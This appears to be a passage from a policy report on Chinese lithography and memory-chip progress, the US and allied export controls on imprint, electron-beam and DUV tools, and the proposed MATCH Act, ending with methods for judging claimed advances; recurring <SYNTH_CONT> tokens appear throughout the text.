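CXMT has since moved on to HBM3E. At the end of August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company was making HBM3E in small quantities. In October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) put the yield at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and cited a source who said the chips performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. 고 (2026), in *中CXMT D램 기술 진전···HBM은 삼성·SK와 격차*, also described low yields, high costs and weaker performance.

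By December the reported yield had risen. *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026) cited an analysis that CXMT had begun mass production with a yield of 40%, better than expected. Such a fast rise is plausible, because CXMT had already sent customers a second version with changes meant to improve yield. But the two figures may not be comparable, since "yield" can mean the share of working dies or of working stacks.

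Raising CXMT's yield from 25% to SK Hynix's 70% would nearly triple the HBM it gets from each wafer. Moving to a denser process would add much less. Micron announced 40% more memory per unit of area when it went from 1z to 1α, without using EUV. For now, CXMT has more to gain from better dies, better stacking and using a larger share of its wafers for HBM than from any new patterning method.

Patterning will probably become a tighter limit around HBM4E. Epoch infers from Huawei's plans that Huawei expects to have memory between HBM3E and HBM4 in performance at the end of 2028, and DUV should be able to support that. Counting only Chinese-made supply for Huawei, Epoch also expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 through larger capacity and better yields. If imprint is ready for DRAM by the time CXMT reaches 1γ, CXMT could use it for the one layer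 that Micron patterns with EUV. But CXMT is not among the companies reported to be testing Canon's machine, and under sanctions it would probably depend on Prinano.

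## What do export controls on these tools already cover?

Canon would need a licence from the Japanese government to sell CXMT an imprint machine, and for some sales it would need an American one too. The American rules already cover nanoimprint, electron-beam writers and X-ray scanners. Most of their current wording comes from *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued and then amended in January 2025. The amendments were still in force in mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The main changes in the bureau's newer rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concern chips and data centres, not chipmaking tools.

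### The lithography entries

Each entry on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). These are the main ones for patterning:

| Entry | Covers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 3B001.f.1 | Optical and X-ray scanners | Wavelength below 193 nm |
| 3B001.f.1 | DUV scanners | Resolution of 45 nm or less, and overlay of 1.50 nm or less |
| 3B993.f.1 | DUV scanners | Resolution of 45 nm or less, and overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm |
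| 3B001.f.2 | Imprint machines | Features of 45 nm or less |
| 3B001.f.5 | Imprint machines | Overlay better than 1.5 nm |
| 3B993.f.2 | Imprint machines | Overlay above 1.5 nm and up to 4.0 nm |
| 3B001.f.3 | Mask writers | Spot under 65 nm and placement error under 17 nm, or second-layer overlay error under 23 nm |
| 3B001.f.4 | Electron-beam direct write | Beam of 15 nm or less, or overlay error under 27 nm |
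| 3B001.i | Imprint templates | Only for chips listed in 3A001 |
| 3C002 | Resists | Includes resists for EUV, imprint and electron beams |

For DUV scanners, the rule defines resolution using the Rayleigh formula with a k1 of 0.25. An immersion scanner therefore has a resolution of 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. This is below the 45 nm limit, so the entry that applies depends on the scanner's overlay. A dry scanner cannot have a numerical aperture above 1, so its resolution at 193 nm is at least 48 nm. The dry scanner that Canon announced in November 2026 therefore falls outside both DUV entries.

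The overlay limits for scanners apply to single-machine overlay, so a scanner with a mix-and-match overlay of 2.5 nm could still fall under the 2.40 nm limit.

The overlay limit for electron-beam writers in 3B001.f.4 is 27 nm, an error that would ruin any advanced layer, so the entry covers almost every direct-write machine accurate enough for production. It also covers many laboratory writers, because a beam of 15 nm or less is enough on its own to bring a machine under the control. This fits TrendForce's report that export controls had kept such machines from leading Chinese institutes.

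The limit for electron-beam resists works less well. ECCN 3C002 covers resists that need a dose of 0.01 µC/mm² (1 µC/cm²) or less. But because of shot noise, fine patterns need doses of around 100 µC/cm² or more, so the resists best suited to advanced chips are not sensitive enough to be covered by this control.

Read literally, the template entry, ECCN 3B001.i, does not cover a template for an AI processor. This is because AI processors are listed under 3A090, not under 3A001, which lists specialized circuits such as radiation-hardened chips. The template might still be covered as an accessory specially designed for an imprint machine.

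Other entries cover equipment and software that help fabs improve production with DUV. They include items that raise a listed scanner's output by more than 1%, software that corrects mask patterns, and inspection tools that detect defects of 21 nm or less. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) added 3B001.f.6, which covers items that improve a DUV scanner's resolution and overlay.

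### Which sales need an American licence

| Entries | Exports from the United States | Machines made elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 3B001.f.2 to f.4 | Licence for China and many other countries | Licence for sales to restricted Chinese factories |
| 3B001.f.1 and f.5 | Licence for China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Licence for the same countries |
| 3B993 | Licence for restricted Chinese factories | Licence for restricted Chinese factories |

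The licence requirement for f.2 to f.4 is an older national-security control. The restriction on factories at first covered only those of 16 listed entities. For machines made abroad, the January 2025 amendment extended it to any Chinese factory that produces advanced logic or DRAM.

The last column depends on foreign direct product rules, which extend American law to goods made abroad. The one for chipmaking equipment covers f.1 and f.5, and a second covers sales to restricted factories. A foreign machine comes under them if any of these is true:

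1. It is the direct product of certain American technology or software.
2. The factory that made it relies on major equipment derived from such technology.
3. It contains a part, such as a chip, from a factory of that kind.

The third condition is by far the broadest. The Bureau of Industry and Security found American tools so common in chip factories that it presumes any chip meets the test. Every modern lithography machine contains chips, so nearly all these machines could come under the rules.

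However, the bureau largely exempts 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, Norway and Britain, and relies on their governments to control exports. South Korea and Taiwan are not among them. If the South Korean firm Esol built an EUV scanner, the firm would need an American licence to sell it to China, unless South Korea had an equivalent control.

The United States has applied this principle to firms in allied countries under an older rule aimed at Huawei. Two German subsidiaries of Bosch made sensors and automotive software using equipment derived from American technology, and Huawei or its affiliates were among the end users. Miller & Chevalier report that Bosch had to pay a penalty of about $36 million in June 2026 because it had no American licence. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments of chipmaking equipment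 it had assembled in South Korea.

### Canon's imprint machine

Canon's FPA-1200NZ2C prints lines 14 nm wide, so it comes under 3B001.f.2. Canon specifies an overlay of 4 nm or better, which also puts the machine under 3B993.f.2. Whether a sale to China needs an American licence depends on where the machine is and who is buying it:

- **From the United States.** If the Texas Institute for Electronics wanted to resell its machine to a Chinese firm, it would need a licence under f.2, whatever the overlay.
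- **From Japan.** Canon would need a Japanese licence but not an American one.
- **From Taiwan or Singapore to an advanced Chinese fab.** Canon would need an American licence, because the exemption for Japanese firms does not cover 3B993 machines shipped from there.
- **From Taiwan or Singapore to a Chinese maker of photonic chips.** Canon would not need an American licence under these entries if the buyer was not a restricted factory. Local controls would still apply.

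If Canon improved the overlay to better than 1.5 nm, f.5 would apply. Canon would then need an American licence to ship the machine from Taiwan to any Chinese customer, unless Taiwan had an equivalent control.

The export control entries for imprint tools do not define overlay, so it is unclear whether the single-machine or the mix-and-match figure counts. The distinction doesn't matter yet, because all of Canon's published figures lie between 1.5 and 4 nm.

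In 2023 Canon's chief executive, Fujio Mitarai, told Bloomberg that he did not expect to be able to sell the machine in China.

### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

Section 744.23 of the US export regulations restricts help for China's own toolmakers. An exporter needs a licence to send China any item with its own entry on the control list if the exporter knows the recipient will use it to develop or produce chipmaking equipment. The equipment does not have to be advanced. It includes scanners that print features smaller than 2.5 micrometres, a limit about 70 times the size of the smallest features an immersion scanner can print in one exposure.

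A listed American laser would therefore need a licence if Prinano wanted one for an imprint machine or Aishengna wanted one for a scanner. The rule also covers indirect supply. If a German firm planned to build a listed American sensor into a stage for Aishengna, the sensor would need a licence even though it would go to Germany first.

This part of section 744.23 does not cover items without their own entry on the control list, such as ordinary bearings, or Japanese or German parts that are outside American jurisdiction. A temporary licence also exempts less sensitive parts that Chinese factories make for American and allied toolmakers. In December 2024 the bureau extended this licence to the end of 2026.

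### The limits for memory

The rules treat HBM as a product and advanced DRAM mainly as a way to identify restricted factories. For HBM, the test in 3A090.c is

bandwidth density = bandwidth / area of the stack or package

An exporter needs a licence to send high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China if its bandwidth density, which is its bandwidth divided by its area, is above 2 GB per second per square millimetre. An HBM3E stack delivers about 1,230 GB per second, so if it covers 120 mm², its density is about 10, five times the limit. All the HBM in production in December 2024 exceeded the limit.

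The bureau presumes it will refuse licences for Chinese companies. A foreign direct product rule for advanced computing extends the control to HBM stacks made abroad, including in South Korea. An exception covers stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB per second per square millimetre that exporters send to China only for packaging, under strict tracking. The control applies to separate stacks, but once a manufacturer has built them into an AI processor, the rules for the processor apply instead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that the new data-centre control also leaves out separate HBM.

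A DRAM factory counts as advanced if its chips meet any of these conditions:

| Measure | December 2024 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one memory cell | Below 0.0019 µm² | Below 0.0026 µm² |
| Memory density | Above 0.288 Gb/mm² | Above 0.20 Gb/mm² |
| Through-silicon vias per die | No limit | More than 3,000 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security changed the limits after six weeks because it had based them on a theoretical model of DRAM with an 18 nm half-pitch. A standard DRAM cell covers six squares whose sides equal the half-pitch, so a cell in that model has an area of 6 × 18² nm², or about 0.0019 µm². The cells in real "18 nm" chips are larger, and the bureau acknowledged that the first limits had missed some of the factories it wanted to restrict.

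The list also covers some equipment for stacking memory. One entry, 3B001.c.4, covers machines that etch through-silicon vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with little variation across the wafer.

### Wassenaar and the allies

The entries for imprint tools and electron-beam writers have counterparts on the Wassenaar Arrangement's shared control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised 3B001 and 3C002 to follow changes the Arrangement's members agreed to in 2017. Each government decides which licences to grant, so the Wassenaar list does not itself ban exports.

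Wassenaar also has a 45 nm limit for DUV scanners, but its version of the resolution formula uses a factor of 0.35 instead of 0.25. An immersion scanner then comes out at

0.35 × 193 / 1.35 = about 50 nm

and escapes the control. The shared list therefore covers imprint and electron-beam machines better than it covers the scanners that China actually uses to make AI chips.

Wassenaar works by consensus, and Russia is a member, so the United States and its allies have added newer controls outside it. In September 2024, after talks with its partners, the Bureau of Industry and Security revised entries such as 3B001 even where Wassenaar had first adopted them. The allies have taken similar steps:

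- **Japan** added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its controls in July 2023. Its existing list already followed Wassenaar on imprint.
- **The Netherlands** began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion scanners in September 2023. It added two older models a year later, and some measurement and inspection equipment in April 2025.
- **The European Union** has a common list based on Wassenaar, which covers firms such as the Austrian imprint maker EV Group. In 2025 it added chipmaking equipment on which Wassenaar's members had not reached consensus.
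- **Britain** keeps its own version of the EU list alongside a separate national one, according to the UK government's *UK Consolidated Strategic Export Control Lists* (2025).

The American overlay limits for imprint tools go beyond the Wassenaar entry, which depends only on feature size. But the difference matters little in Japan or the EU for a machine that prints features of 45 nm or less, because the exporter needs a licence to send it to China anyway.

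The MATCH Act would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The bill was still before Congress in early December, when Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported on European opposition to it.

### What the controls miss

**Self-assembly materials.** No entry covers block copolymers, which don't count as resists because light does not pattern them. A different part of section 744.23 restricts American supplies of any kind to factories that make advanced chips, so an American polymer maker would still need a licence to supply SMIC's most advanced fabs, though a German or Japanese supplier might not.

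Lace's planned helium-atom machine would fall outside both the scanner entry, which covers light and X-rays, and the direct-write entry, which covers electron beams. Norway could control it under its own law.

**Accelerator light sources.** ECCN 3B001 covers complete EUV scanners and components specially designed for them. A source like the one xLight is developing for ASML's scanners would probably count as such a component. The lithography entries do not cover general-purpose magnets and electron guns, which many research laboratories use.

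In January 2025 the bureau extended 3B993 to specially designed components, but parts also used in other kinds of machine can fall outside the definition. According to Miller & Chevalier, the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for closing loopholes in the controls on chipmaking subsystems. The main changes in the November 2026 rule do not address those loopholes.

US law restricts unpublished technology for making the listed machines, but not published research. For EUV scanners and the most accurate imprint machines, the country-wide licence requirement exempts "deemed exports", where a company shares controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States. A separate rule limits how US citizens and residents may help China obtain such equipment, but it does not apply to foreign engineers such as ASML's former Dutch or Chinese staff.

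Prinano's imprint machines and Zhejiang University's electron-beam writer are made in China, so they do not have to cross a border to reach a Chinese fab. The foreign direct product rules also apply to transfers within China, so some of these sales legally need an American licence if the machine contains a chip made with American tools. But the United States has no practical way to stop one Chinese company from delivering a machine to another. It can restrict the supply of parts and put the companies on its Entity List, which limits what foreign suppliers may sell them.

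## Should controls reach tools that are not yet ready for production?

Export controls already cover some immature tools, including Canon's imprint machine. Governments could go further by refusing all licences for such tools, restricting parts and materials, or limiting joint research. These measures might keep a promising method out of China or push Chinese firms to develop it themselves.

### The case for acting early

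Controlling a tool before it is ready for production costs little because suppliers have few sales to lose. ASML sold nearly $12 billion of equipment to China in 2024, more than a third of its revenue, according to the American Enterprise Institute. If Canon's imprint machine costs a tenth as much as an EUV scanner, or $15–40 million, blocking five sales a year would cost Canon $75–200 million in revenue.

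Early controls also leave buyers less time to stockpile. The United States tightened its rules in October 2022, but the Netherlands did not control older immersion scanners until September 2024. The American Enterprise Institute says this delay gave Chinese firms two years to stock up. Those firms bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest American and allied suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to CNAS. CSIS thinks stockpiling is the most likely explanation for such growth.

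The strongest argument for controlling unfinished tools is that chipmakers learn by helping to develop them. Toolmakers improve new tools by working with chipmakers, as ASML did with its customers on EUV. If CXMT had tested Canon's machine alongside Kioxia and Micron, its engineers would have learned where imprint defects come from and which remedies fail. Some of that knowledge could have reached Prinano. A ban imposed after the tool was ready would be too late to prevent this.

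### The case against

A new control shows Chinese planners which methods foreign governments take seriously. This hardly matters for imprint and electron-beam lithography, which companies have promoted for decades. It could matter more for an obscure material, such as a particular polymer for self-assembly.

A more serious drawback is that controls protect Chinese toolmakers from foreign competition. Chinese fabs have shown little interest in domestic scanners while they can buy from ASML, and they would probably also choose Canon over Prinano. With Canon excluded, Prinano gets the orders and the feedback that comes with them. But China's own quota for domestic equipment already provides much of this protection.

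Controls may hurt small foreign developers more than they would hurt ASML. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts in July 2024 that the company's sales depend on world demand for wafers, wherever fabs make them. If Chinese fabs cannot buy a scanner, a fab elsewhere probably will. Multibeam and Lace cannot count on this, because few chipmakers anywhere want their machines yet. Such firms can easily fail, as MAPPER's bankruptcy shows, and a few Chinese orders could decide whether one survives.

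Early controls can also obstruct basic research. A strict rule against joint work on EUV sources might have stopped the microbunching experiment in Berlin, in which Tsinghua researchers took part.

Finally, a ban on foreign sales cannot keep a tool out of China if a Chinese company, such as Prinano, already makes it.

### What past controls show

The Netherlands blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, before China had one. Seven years later, there is no public evidence that China has made a chip with EUV. By contrast, Chinese firms bought several hundred immersion scanners before the Dutch restricted most of them, and SMIC now makes AI chips with those machines. This is good evidence that governments can block a machine's delivery more easily than they can control its use afterward.

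However, chipmakers were already using EUV in volume production in 2019. The case therefore supports denying a tool before the buyer has it, but it doesn't support denying tools that don't yet work. EUV also has a single supplier and is much harder to copy than immersion DUV, so timing explains only part of the difference.

The EUV case shows why an early licence requirement is useful. The sale already needed a licence, so the Dutch government could stop it without writing a new rule.

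The refusal may have accelerated China's effort to build its own EUV equipment, though China had already set that goal in 2015. AI Futures Project dates serious efforts to 2021, which is consistent with acceleration, but nobody can know how hard China would have tried if SMIC had owned ASML's machines.

Electron-beam writers are a closer test, because governments restricted them even though they are too slow for mass production. Chinese institutes that reportedly could not buy foreign writers are now discussing buying them from Zhejiang University. The case of Prinano's imprint tool is similar. Early controls did not stop China from developing either tool, and they probably helped create customers for both. They may also have delayed both tools, since Chinese engineers had fewer foreign machines to use and study.

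The effect of controls is difficult to separate from that of Chinese policy. CSIS notes that China's government was already calling for self-sufficiency in chip technology in 2006. YMTC feared US controls and began removing American equipment before any significant ones applied to it. China also came to dominate solar-cell manufacturing equipment, which the United States did not restrict. Leaving a tool uncontrolled therefore does not guarantee that Chinese firms will keep buying it from abroad.

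Data on China's toolmakers are also ambiguous. CSIS found that research spending at the eight largest listed firms grew very fast both before and after the controls, with a slight slowdown after 2021. This counts against the idea that the controls alone caused the growth. The slowdown might mean that controls cut off foreign help, or that fabs stockpiling foreign machines temporarily bought fewer domestic ones. Yole Group's later figures fit better with the argument that controls spur domestic toolmaking, since the domestic share of China's equipment market nearly tripled between 2021 and 2025.

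Governments tend to restrict the technologies that are hardest to copy, so slow Chinese progress in lithography could be due to the controls, the difficulty of lithography, or both.

The controls' measured effects on foreign toolmakers have been milder than critics might expect. According to CSIS, the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, although the 2024 figure was an estimate. Stockpiling probably brought some of these sales forward. China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen from over a third to about a fifth.

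The controls did change where American firms ship from. Their equipment sales in China were 1.6 times US equipment exports to China in 2021, and 3.1 times in 2024. CSIS thinks the controls probably caused much of this shift, because some rules applied only to machines shipped from American soil. A control on an imprint or electron-beam start-up could have the same effect unless allied countries adopted it too. But all these figures come from large companies with established products, so they are weak evidence about whether a small developer would survive losing its Chinese customers.

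### Options for each method

The table shows where each kind of control could apply. The last row gives examples of events that might justify a review.

| Option | Imprint | Electron beam | Self-assembly | New light sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | Mix-and-match overlay | Beam current | Polymer's natural period | EUV power at the scanner |
| Country-wide denial | Canon's machines | Foreign writers | Specialized polymers | Complete sources |
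| Components | Template-making tools, sensors | Electron sources, beam switches | Polymer ingredients | Mirrors, lasers |
| Servicing | Few or no foreign machines to service | Imported laboratory writers | ASML's scanners | Nothing yet |
| Technology and staff | Template and defect know-how | Beam control | Heating and etching recipes | Source and mirror engineers |
| Research security | Trials with chipmakers | Trials with chipmakers | Trials with chipmakers | Accelerator experiments |
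| Review after | First volume memory product | One wafer an hour at 20 nm | Fewer than 1 defect per cm² | First working chip from a Chinese scanner |

The American Enterprise Institute wants thresholds based on a machine's capabilities, such as its overlay, instead of the buyer's stated use. For electron-beam machines, current would be a better measure than the spot size used in today's rules. A threshold of 1 µA would exempt laboratory writers, which have currents of around 20 nA, but would restrict any machine able to write a half-covered layer in ten hours. Foreign firms could then compete with Zhejiang University for research customers. But Chinese engineers could use the imported writers to make prototypes and perhaps masks, and could take them apart.

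Denying exports to all of China would stop an unrestricted Chinese firm from buying a machine and passing it to SMIC. It would also block sales to makers of photonic chips, who could turn to Prinano instead. Those customers need much less accurate overlay, so a threshold based on overlay accuracy could allow some of those sales, but only if Canon offered a less accurate model.

The American Enterprise Institute would restrict complete machines first and leave components to later legislation, because assembling a scanner from parts is much harder than buying one. That order makes sense for immersion DUV, but less sense for methods where Chinese firms already build their own machines. For those methods, parts are the main thing left to restrict, though cutting off a foreign part also gives toolmakers more reason to develop a domestic one.

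Controls on knowledge are most effective when they target unpublished designs and hands-on help. Governments can require a licence before a company trains a Chinese customer or shares template recipes, but they cannot erase what a former ASML engineer knows. Research rules could focus on joint process trials with chipmakers and exempt publishable physics.

Milestone reviews would avoid heavy restrictions on methods that never work. But a trigger known in advance encourages buyers to stock up before it takes effect, as Chinese fabs did when they expected new American rules every year. A licence requirement already in place by then reduces this risk, because officials could see and refuse the orders. The best-supported approach is therefore to require licences early, refuse sales and technical help to advanced chipmakers, and keep the rules for research narrow.

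### The MATCH Act

The main proposal before the US Congress, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), would go much further. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the Senate version in April with support from both parties. The bill would give the US government 150 days to persuade allies to match its controls. If an ally did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American law to that country's machines, either directly or through essential parts.

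Representative Michael Baumgartner offered a softer version in June in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). By December, negotiators had also softened the servicing rules, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

| | Senate bill, April | House amendment, June | Reported compromise, December |
|---|---|---|---|
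| Time for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days |
| Licences for listed tools | Denial | Presumption of denial | – |
| Servicing at restricted sites | Denial | Licence required | US permission required |
| Expiry | None | After five years | – |

Buyers could stockpile tools during these delays. At its 2025 rate, ASML would ship about 54 immersion scanners worldwide in 150 days and 86 in 240 days.

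Both the Senate bill and the House amendment cover tools that are not ready for production. Their minimum lists include the existing entries for imprint machines and electron-beam writers. The Senate bill would also let officials add other equipment unless China makes enough of it to meet 75% of demand and chipmakers outside China would be at least as willing to use the Chinese tool in volume production as the market leader's. Prinano's machines fall far short of the second condition, so an imprint tool would qualify for control even though imprint has not succeeded in logic chips anywhere.

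The wording also affects whether the controls reach Chinese developers. The Senate bill restricts any Chinese "producer, manufacturer, or developer" of chipmaking equipment, along with its partners in joint research, so it could cover Zhejiang University or the Shenzhen EUV team before either sold a machine. The House amendment mentions only producers and manufacturers.

Both texts would restrict nearly any part that contains a chip, including Japanese and German parts that current American rules often miss. Neither names block copolymers, but both would restrict supplying advanced fabs with American polymers or with foreign polymers that have enough of a link to American technology. The House amendment would also require officials to assess whether optics, lasers and electrostatic chucks (which hold a wafer flat) could be chokepoints.

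Supporters of the MATCH Act have tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported in August that the Senate's version included the Act, along with two bills on AI chips. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to include all three in the final package. But *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, has since called the Act too broad and suggested that it might have to wait until next year. As of 8 December, Congress had not passed it.

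### Who supports tighter controls

Most of the debate in Washington and Europe is about immersion DUV, and imprint and electron beams are mentioned almost in passing. The American Enterprise Institute and CNAS both want to stop sales and servicing of immersion scanners that can make advanced chips. Both prefer an agreement with allies but would let the United States act alone if talks failed. CNAS admits that ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron would bear the commercial losses, while American chip and AI companies would benefit from weaker Chinese competition.

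CSIS argues that partial controls are the worst choice, because they give China nearly all the motivation to replace foreign tools while denying it little. It recommends making this effort as expensive and complicated as possible, since no change in American policy would persuade China to abandon it. The argument is strongest for immersion DUV, where trade is large. For imprint, a partial control may be enough, because China has few foreign machines to learn from.

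Conservative groups including American Compass and Heritage Action support the MATCH Act, as does Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. In August the White House and the technology industry opposed it and the two chip bills. A senior European official says the White House has since described the MATCH Act only as an initiative of Congress (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that a statute would prevent a future president from lifting the controls unilaterally.

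The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and economic risks (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions go "far, far too far" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants allies to agree on controls through consultation. JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, 葉 reports, and Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could also lose business.

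These objections mainly concern American control over allied exports and the loss of DUV sales. Allies might agree more readily on stricter licensing for imprint and electron-beam tools, whose export they already control and which earn their companies little in China.

### Could a servicing ban backfire?

Supporters of a servicing ban expect the scanners China already has to deteriorate as a result. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, says the MATCH Act could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years. CNAS adds that China would have to divide its few experienced lithography engineers between repairing old machines and developing new ones.

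The engineer who writes as @lithos_graphein fears instead that a ban would help Aishengna learn from ASML's machines. A ban could do both. It would probably reduce output at first, and any gain to Aishengna would come later.

The size of the fleet also limits what a ban could achieve. Even under the harsh assumptions used earlier, about 3% of the scanners could print all the logic dies Huawei wants in 2026. If fabs could keep those scanners accurate with parts from the rest, production of older kinds of chips would fall long before production of AI processors did.

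A servicing ban would also give Chinese fabs a stronger reason to try imprint and electron beams, which can replace a scanner on some layers. It would encourage self-assembly less, because that method still needs a scanner to print the guide. The reported compromise, which requires US permission for servicing, could reduce these risks if officials allowed servicing at factories making older chips and refused it on SMIC's advanced lines. SMIC could still move machines or spare parts between its factories, so ASML's engineers would have to track where each one went.

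## How can analysts tell real progress from announcements?

Governments can tie their controls to milestones only if outsiders can tell when a toolmaker reaches one. Announcements usually lead with the smallest feature a tool has printed, but a laboratory instrument can beat ASML's best scanner on that measure. In 2024 Zyvex Labs, a Texas company, copied at 40% of the size a test pattern that imec had printed with ASML's newest EUV scanner. Zyvex Labs' *Atomically-Precise Nano-Imprint Lithography* gives a pitch of 7.7 nm, compared with 19 nm for the original. But the company drew its copy with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which is far too slow for production. It cites Tennant's law, a rule of thumb that throughput falls with the fifth power of resolution, so lines half as wide would take 32 times as long to draw.

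### A ladder of evidence

The table runs from the easiest evidence to obtain to the hardest.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fine lines in resist | The method can form the shape | Speed, placement, and whether the pattern survives etching |
| A full 26 × 33 mm field | It works over the area of a large die | Alignment with other layers |
| Overlay between layers | The layers could connect | Defects, and matching with other machines |
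| Defect density over many wafers | That layer could have a usable yield | How many defects are fatal |
| Working test memory | The layers connect electrically | Irregular circuits, since spare cells hide faults |
| Working logic | The method can make a real design | Yield and cost |
| Repeat tool orders | A customer wants more | What the tools are for |
| Steady wafer output | The tools run reliably | How many dies work |
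| Chips in products | The whole process works well enough to sell | Yield, cost and which tools the fab used |

Developers often publish a flawless electron-microscope image, but an image covers too small an area to be good evidence of a low defect density. If engineers find no defects in an area A, they can be about 95% confident that the true density is below 3/A. For an image of 100 square micrometres, that limit is 3 million defects per cm². For a flawless 300 mm wafer, it is 0.004 per cm², which is low enough for one layer of an AI processor. But templates wear out and machines drift, so a convincing test has to cover thousands of wafers.

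A light source cannot print a pattern by itself, so it does not meet even the first milestone. Langdao Silex claims that 90% of its EUV source is Chinese-made, but *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes output power and long-term stability as major challenges. A Russian start-up promises to expose a wafer in five minutes instead of two weeks, but TechRadar's *Russia's new lithograph could arrive already behind the rest of the world* reports that it has so far tested a component with many cathodes, not a full machine.

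Zhejiang University's electron-beam writer, Xizhi, has reached the first rung, but so have many research machines. Shanghai Jiao Tong University already uses a writer with the same 8 nm line width. The university's *Electron Beam Direct Write Lithography System (EBL)* lists that writer's overlay as 12 nm, several times too large for SMIC's tightest wires. National Taiwan University's *E-beam Lithography* also lists an 8 nm line width for a Japanese machine. Chen reports that Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, has discussed buying a Xizhi, which doesn't mean it has ordered one.

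The evidence is stronger for ASML's newest EUV scanners, known as High-NA because their mirrors collect a wider cone of light. The first one shipped in late 2023, and High-NA scanners had processed 500,000 wafers by December 2025, according to Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV*. The first laptop processors made with them shipped in mid-2026 (TNW, *ASML’s $400M chipmaking machine just shipped its first laptop processors*). ASML (2026) reports more than a million wafers at Intel alone, but that total includes testing and research. It also says that overlay meets Intel's expectations, but gives no figure. The processors are better evidence than the wafer count because anyone can buy one and cut it open.

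### Where the evidence comes from

| Source | Most useful for | How secrecy or publicity distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and conferences | Resolution, full fields, overlay, defects, test chips | Companies show their best wafers and withhold valuable methods |
| Patents | What a company is trying to do | Applications usually appear 18 months late, and the invention need not work |
| Tenders and contracts | Tool orders by public institutions | Private fabs and secret projects need not publish theirs |
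| Company filings | Tool orders, customers, revenue | Unlisted companies disclose little, and listed ones want investors |
| Customs data | Imported tools and parts | Domestic tools never appear, and smugglers mislabel parts |
| Hiring | Which skills a project lacks | Advertisements describe ambitions, and secret projects recruit privately |
| Template and resist orders | Steady wafer output | Suppliers rarely name customers, and stockpiling looks like use |
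| Satellite images | New factories and accelerators | They show buildings, not yields |
| Teardowns | Working logic, chips in products | Only chips that outsiders can obtain, which all passed testing |

Chinese public institutions publish a lot about what they buy. In May 2026 the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences issued a tender for a lithography machine that writes with a laser. A contract from the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology lists the supplier of another laser machine, the price (4.128 million yuan, or about $600,000) and a delivery time of ten months. Neither machine is suited to making AI processors, but the documents show that buyers committed money.

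Filings can also show whether a toolmaker has a real business. A Chinese maker of laser direct-write machines reports 16 customers in advanced packaging in a draft listing document on the Hong Kong stock exchange's site. Its revenue rose from 829 million yuan in 2023 to 1,408 million in 2025. But much of its business is in circuit boards, so the growth is weak evidence of progress in making fine chip patterns.

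The most useful evidence differs by route. Imprint machines use so little resist that orders for the material would be easy to miss. A film averaging 50 nm thick takes about 3.5 microlitres per wafer, so 20 layers on 100,000 wafers would need only about 7 litres, not counting waste. The same work could use up 10,000 templates, which would be much harder to hide. For an accelerator, analysts can learn more from buildings than from supplies. Tsinghua's planned storage ring, with a circumference of 100–150 metres, would be 32–48 metres across.

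All these methods are better at detecting volume production than at detecting a military programme. A factory that processed 600 wafers a year could fit inside an ordinary research building, and its chips would probably never go on sale.

Developers can have political or financial reasons to publicize their work. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suggests to Jo that China may be announcing prototypes partly to persuade the United States to lift its controls. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, adds that state-funded projects have to show results and attract more money. An American start-up raising capital has a similar reason to announce early.

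### Prinano's imprint machines

Prinano has sold machines, but its evidence of progress is much stronger for photonic chips than for AI processors.

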